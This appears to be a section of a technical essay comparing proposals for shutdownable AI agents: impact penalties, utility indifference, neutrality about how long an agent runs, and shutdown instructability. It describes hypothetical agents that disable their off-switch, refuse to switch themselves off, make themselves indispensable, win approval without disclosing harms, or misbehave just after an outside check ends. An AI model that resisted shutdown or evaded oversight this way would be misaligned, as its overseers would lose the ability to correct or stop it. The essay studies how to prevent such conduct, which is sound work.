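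### Assuming that nobody will switch the agent off

The penalty on late damage shrinks when the agent expects to be shut down before the damage occurs. A direct fix is to calculate the auxiliary Q-values as if the agent would never be shut down. In the formula for the robot's loss, L = (γ(1 − q))ᵏ, this sets the shutdown chance q to zero, leaving L = γᵏ.

With a discount factor of 0.996 and a 5 percent chance of shutdown per step, a flood 50 steps away now gives L = 0.82 instead of 0.06, and the robot takes the long route. A flood just after a known last step now incurs nearly the full penalty instead of none. Discounting alone still weakens the penalty, and the robot opens the valve only for floods more than about 400 steps away.

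The repair has a serious cost, because AUP discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch only if the agent expects someone to use it. The general formula is a derivation from Turner's definitions, not a result from his essay. If an auxiliary goal is worth V while the agent is on, and people will shut the agent down with probability p unless it disables the off-switch now, then:

Penalty for disabling the off-switch = V − (1 − p) · V = p · V

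Assuming that shutdown never happens sets p to zero, which makes the penalty zero. In Turner's grid with a 95 percent chance of shutdown, the penalty falls from 1.9 to zero. Any remaining penalty comes from the physical act, such as cutting a cable.

The effect on voluntary shutdown depends on how the designer implements the assumption. If the designer leaves only shutdown by people out of the calculation, an agent that switches itself off seems to give up a guaranteed future, so its penalty rises from (1 − p) · V to V. In the same grid, the penalty rises from 0.1 to 2, and the agent will never switch itself off, even when someone asks it to. If the designer leaves out every way of being off, the agent gets no penalty for switching itself off either.

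The assumption also means that people's disapproval no longer affects the penalty, because it did so only through the risk of shutdown.

Meanwhile, the agent still plans its task with its true beliefs. It knows that disabling the switch would let it collect more task reward, and the penalty no longer offsets this gain. The designer could make the same assumption in the task reward, which would remove the gain:

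| Shutdown in the task reward | Shutdown in the penalty | Penalty for late damage | Disabling the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | True belief | Small if shutdown is likely | A gain, but a larger penalty in Turner's grid |
| True belief | Assumed away | Reduced only by discounting | A gain and no penalty |
| Assumed away | Assumed away | Reduced only by discounting | No gain and no penalty |

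The last row resembles utility indifference, an older proposal that gives the agent a compensating reward for being shut down. According to Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, such an agent effectively plans as if no shutdown instruction could arrive, so it has no reason to resist one or prepare for one. It may let the off-switch break, or build other agents that don't shut down.

Another proposal is to make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley and colleagues object that the agent might discover the truth, or that the false belief might lead to other false beliefs that make it less capable. Putting the assumption in the penalty instead avoids both problems, since the agent can calculate a hypothetical future without believing in it.

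### Using two beliefs at once

A designer could use the assumption for effects on the world and the true belief for shutdown:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ*(s, ∅)| + ν · |P(off | a) − P(off | ∅)|

Here Qᵢ* is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i if the agent could never be off, P(off) is the agent's real estimate of its chance of being shut down, and ν is a weight. Opening the valve changes the Q-values, and disabling the off-switch changes P(off) by p. The formula sketches what the repair would need, and nobody has tested it in the work described here.

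This approach requires a model of the world in which shutdown is a separate event that the designer can remove while everything else continues. This is easy in a grid world with an off-switch, but harder if the flood would also short-circuit the robot's charging station. If the resulting power loss counts as a shutdown, the model leaves it out, and the imaginary robot keeps working under water. If the power loss counts as damage, the robot has no future in the calculation, and the penalty for anything that happens afterwards disappears again.

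The switch term also keeps a weakness of Turner's version, because disabling the off-switch barely changes P(off) when the agent thinks shutdown is unlikely.

Under causal indifference, as Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent looks for a policy that does well both in a world where it receives a shutdown instruction and in a world where it doesn't. It adds the two results together and ignores how its actions affect which world comes about. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing the instruction, but it has to remain able to follow it, which gives it a reason not to build agents that would keep running.

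Causal indifference could replace the switch term, and the Q-values that assume survival would account for the flood. But causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed, and people who don't know about the valve can't decide sensibly whether to shut the robot down.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's proposal aims for an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down, in which case the penalty wouldn't have to protect the off-switch. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of equal length, where a trajectory is its whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Given two trajectories of different lengths, it should choose between them at random, however good or bad either one is.

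In practice, an agent can't choose a length with certainty, since each action leaves some chance of an early or late shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under further conditions that capable agents will probably meet, such an agent will be neutral, meaning it won't sacrifice anything to make one length more likely than another. It therefore won't use resources to resist shutdown.

They trained simple agents in nine grid worlds. In the main example, the agent has four steps to collect coins, and a button gives it four more. The agent plays the same grid many times and can't tell which round it is in. Its reward for a coin of value c is

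b^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where b is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a life of this length. With b = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the short life twice earns 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it a third time, and 1.11 times for switching to the long one. Dividing by m means that a long life earns no extra reward just for offering more coins.

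Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button nearly every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and, whether or not they pressed it, collected the most valuable coin they could reach. The agents with the new reward didn't need much more training than the ordinary agents.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. One test put the language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from over half to 1 percent or less for both models. A probability of 0.30 is still far from the zero that the theory predicts for a neutral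 agent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this kind of training reduces performance too much. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off not paying their taxes. This person ignores how paying taxes affects their chance of going to jail. Similarly, an agent that does its best for each given game length ignores how its actions change that length. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long game can make the number the agent misses as large as one likes.

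With two lengths, the agent still plays the longer game half the time, so it loses at most half the coins on average. The objection has more force in training than in deployment, where a neutral agent doesn't choose a length at random. It can still make long-term investments, because these bring returns if it turns out to run for a long time. But it won't give anything up to make a long run more likely.

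Neither these experiments nor the theory covers harm after shutdown. A life ends at shutdown, so a flood that comes later isn't part of any life the agent compares. Whatever the length of its life, the robot earns 1.0 for opening the valve and 0.9 for taking the long route, so it opens the valve. Turner's idea of threatening to shut the agent down wouldn't help, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown.

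However, the designer can add a penalty to the preferences between lives of equal length. Suppose the robot might run for 10 or 100 steps, the flood would come after 20, and the penalty is AUP without discounting. In a 10-step life, opening the valve has no penalty and is better than the long route by 0.1. In a 100-step life, the robot loses 80 percent of its auxiliary value, so opening the valve is worth 0.6, which is 0.3 less than the long route. Under the theory, the designer can choose how much weight each length gets, and the robot takes the long route if the 100-step life gets more than a quarter of the weight.

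This has much the same effect as assuming survival, but it doesn't undermine the off-switch. The robot acts as if a long life were fairly likely, but its neutrality still gives it no reason to use resources to bring one about. This approach still wouldn't cover a flood that happens after the longest life on the designer's list.

### Making shutdown safe for people

Carey and Everitt start from people's interests instead of the agent's. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, which means that it always shuts down when told to, along with any agents it has created. It must ensure that the person in charge is vigilant, which means that they request shutdown whenever they would expect to do better with the agent off. And it must be cautious:

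E[U if the agent is shut down] ≥ 0

Here U is the person's utility and 0 is a neutral outcome. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, the person's expected utility is at least 0. For longer tasks, they treat each step as a separate shutdown problem.

Caution applies to the case that attainable utility misses. If someone switches the robot off after it has opened the valve, U can include the flood, because the person still needs the storeroom. Carey and Everitt added the condition to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. A robot does this if it opens a valve that only it can close in time, because a vigilant person would then have good reason to leave it running.

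Vigilance protects less against late effects. If the flood will come whether or not the robot stays on, switching it off gains nothing, so even a vigilant person need not do it. Vigilance also depends on what the person knows, so someone who has no idea where the water goes can count as vigilant and still let the robot carry on.

Caution can also allow side effects, because it applies to the total value of the outcome. If the delivery is worth 1.0 to the person and the flood does them 0.8 of harm, the total is still positive, and the robot may open the valve even though it could have taken the long route. An impact penalty would count the flood separately.

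The main difficulty is that the designer would need to know U. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew U could simply build an agent to maximize it. As stand-ins for caution, they suggest AUP and the future-task method. Ordinary AUP fits badly because the condition concerns what happens when the agent is off, when every attainable utility is zero. The future-task method fits better because its hypothetical tasks don't depend on whether the agent keeps running. AUP calculated as if the agent survived would also work, provided obedience protects the off-switch.

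### A separate goal for the off-switch

Nayebi divides the agent's objective into five parts, ranked from highest to lowest: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a violation of a higher-ranked part.

A separate goal covers the off-switch. It compares whether the switch would work after the agent's action with whether it would work if the agent did nothing. In Nayebi's definition, a switch works if the agent would end up off after it waits and a person tells it to stop. The likelihood of that instruction doesn't matter, so an agent that sees only a 0.1 percent chance of shutdown still receives the full penalty for breaking the switch. This solves the problem with the switch term in the two-belief penalty and would let a designer assume survival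 elsewhere.

The low-impact goal is the belief-based version of AUP, which measures impact only one step ahead and so doesn't penalize the flood. Ranking it above the task doesn't help, because a penalty of zero stays zero at any weight. Deference and truthfulness also allow the flood. The robot must propose opening the valve and wait for approval, and everything it says must be true, but it can get approval without mentioning the storeroom.

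The framework does allow auxiliary utilities that look further ahead. One of Nayebi's examples is the chance that the agent will be switched off within k steps if it does nothing. A designer could define a similar utility for the chance that the storeroom stays dry for the next 500 steps. Opening the valve would immediately lower this utility. The forecast already assumes that the agent does nothing, so it makes little difference whether the agent is on when the water arrives. The designer would have to think of the storeroom in advance, and a flood after step 500 would still incur no penalty.

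In the single-step version of Nayebi's model, the environment keeps changing while the agent is off. In the multi-step version, shutdown leads to a final state with a fixed utility per step, so water already on its way never arrives in the model. Nayebi's guarantee of a net benefit for people also uses a weaker form of caution than Carey and Everitt's condition. It requires only that shutting the agent down before it has done anything would be acceptable, whereas Carey and Everitt's condition includes whatever the agent has done before someone switches it off.

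Checking an agent from outside also involves an end date. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules. A program can check a limited number of steps, but an agent programmed to misbehave one step after the check ends would pass.

| Approach | What protects the off-switch | Harm that arrives after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
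| Thornley and colleagues | The agent won't pay to change when shutdown comes | Not covered, unless the designer adds a penalty for it |
| Carey and Everitt | Obedience and vigilance | Covered if U includes it, but other benefits can offset it |
| Nayebi | A separate goal, ranked above low impact | Covered only if an auxiliary utility changes one step after the action |

Longer forecasts might leave an agent that follows Nayebi's ranking with nothing useful that it is allowed to do. The further ahead the auxiliary utilities extend, the more actions will change at least one of them slightly, and even a slight change outranks the task. Nayebi suggests ignoring any impact below a threshold when the gaps between the weights are hard to maintain. This would let the agent work again, but it would also exempt late effects that the agent considers unlikely. If the robot puts the chance of a flood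 at 2 percent and the threshold is 5 percent, it can open the valve without a penalty.
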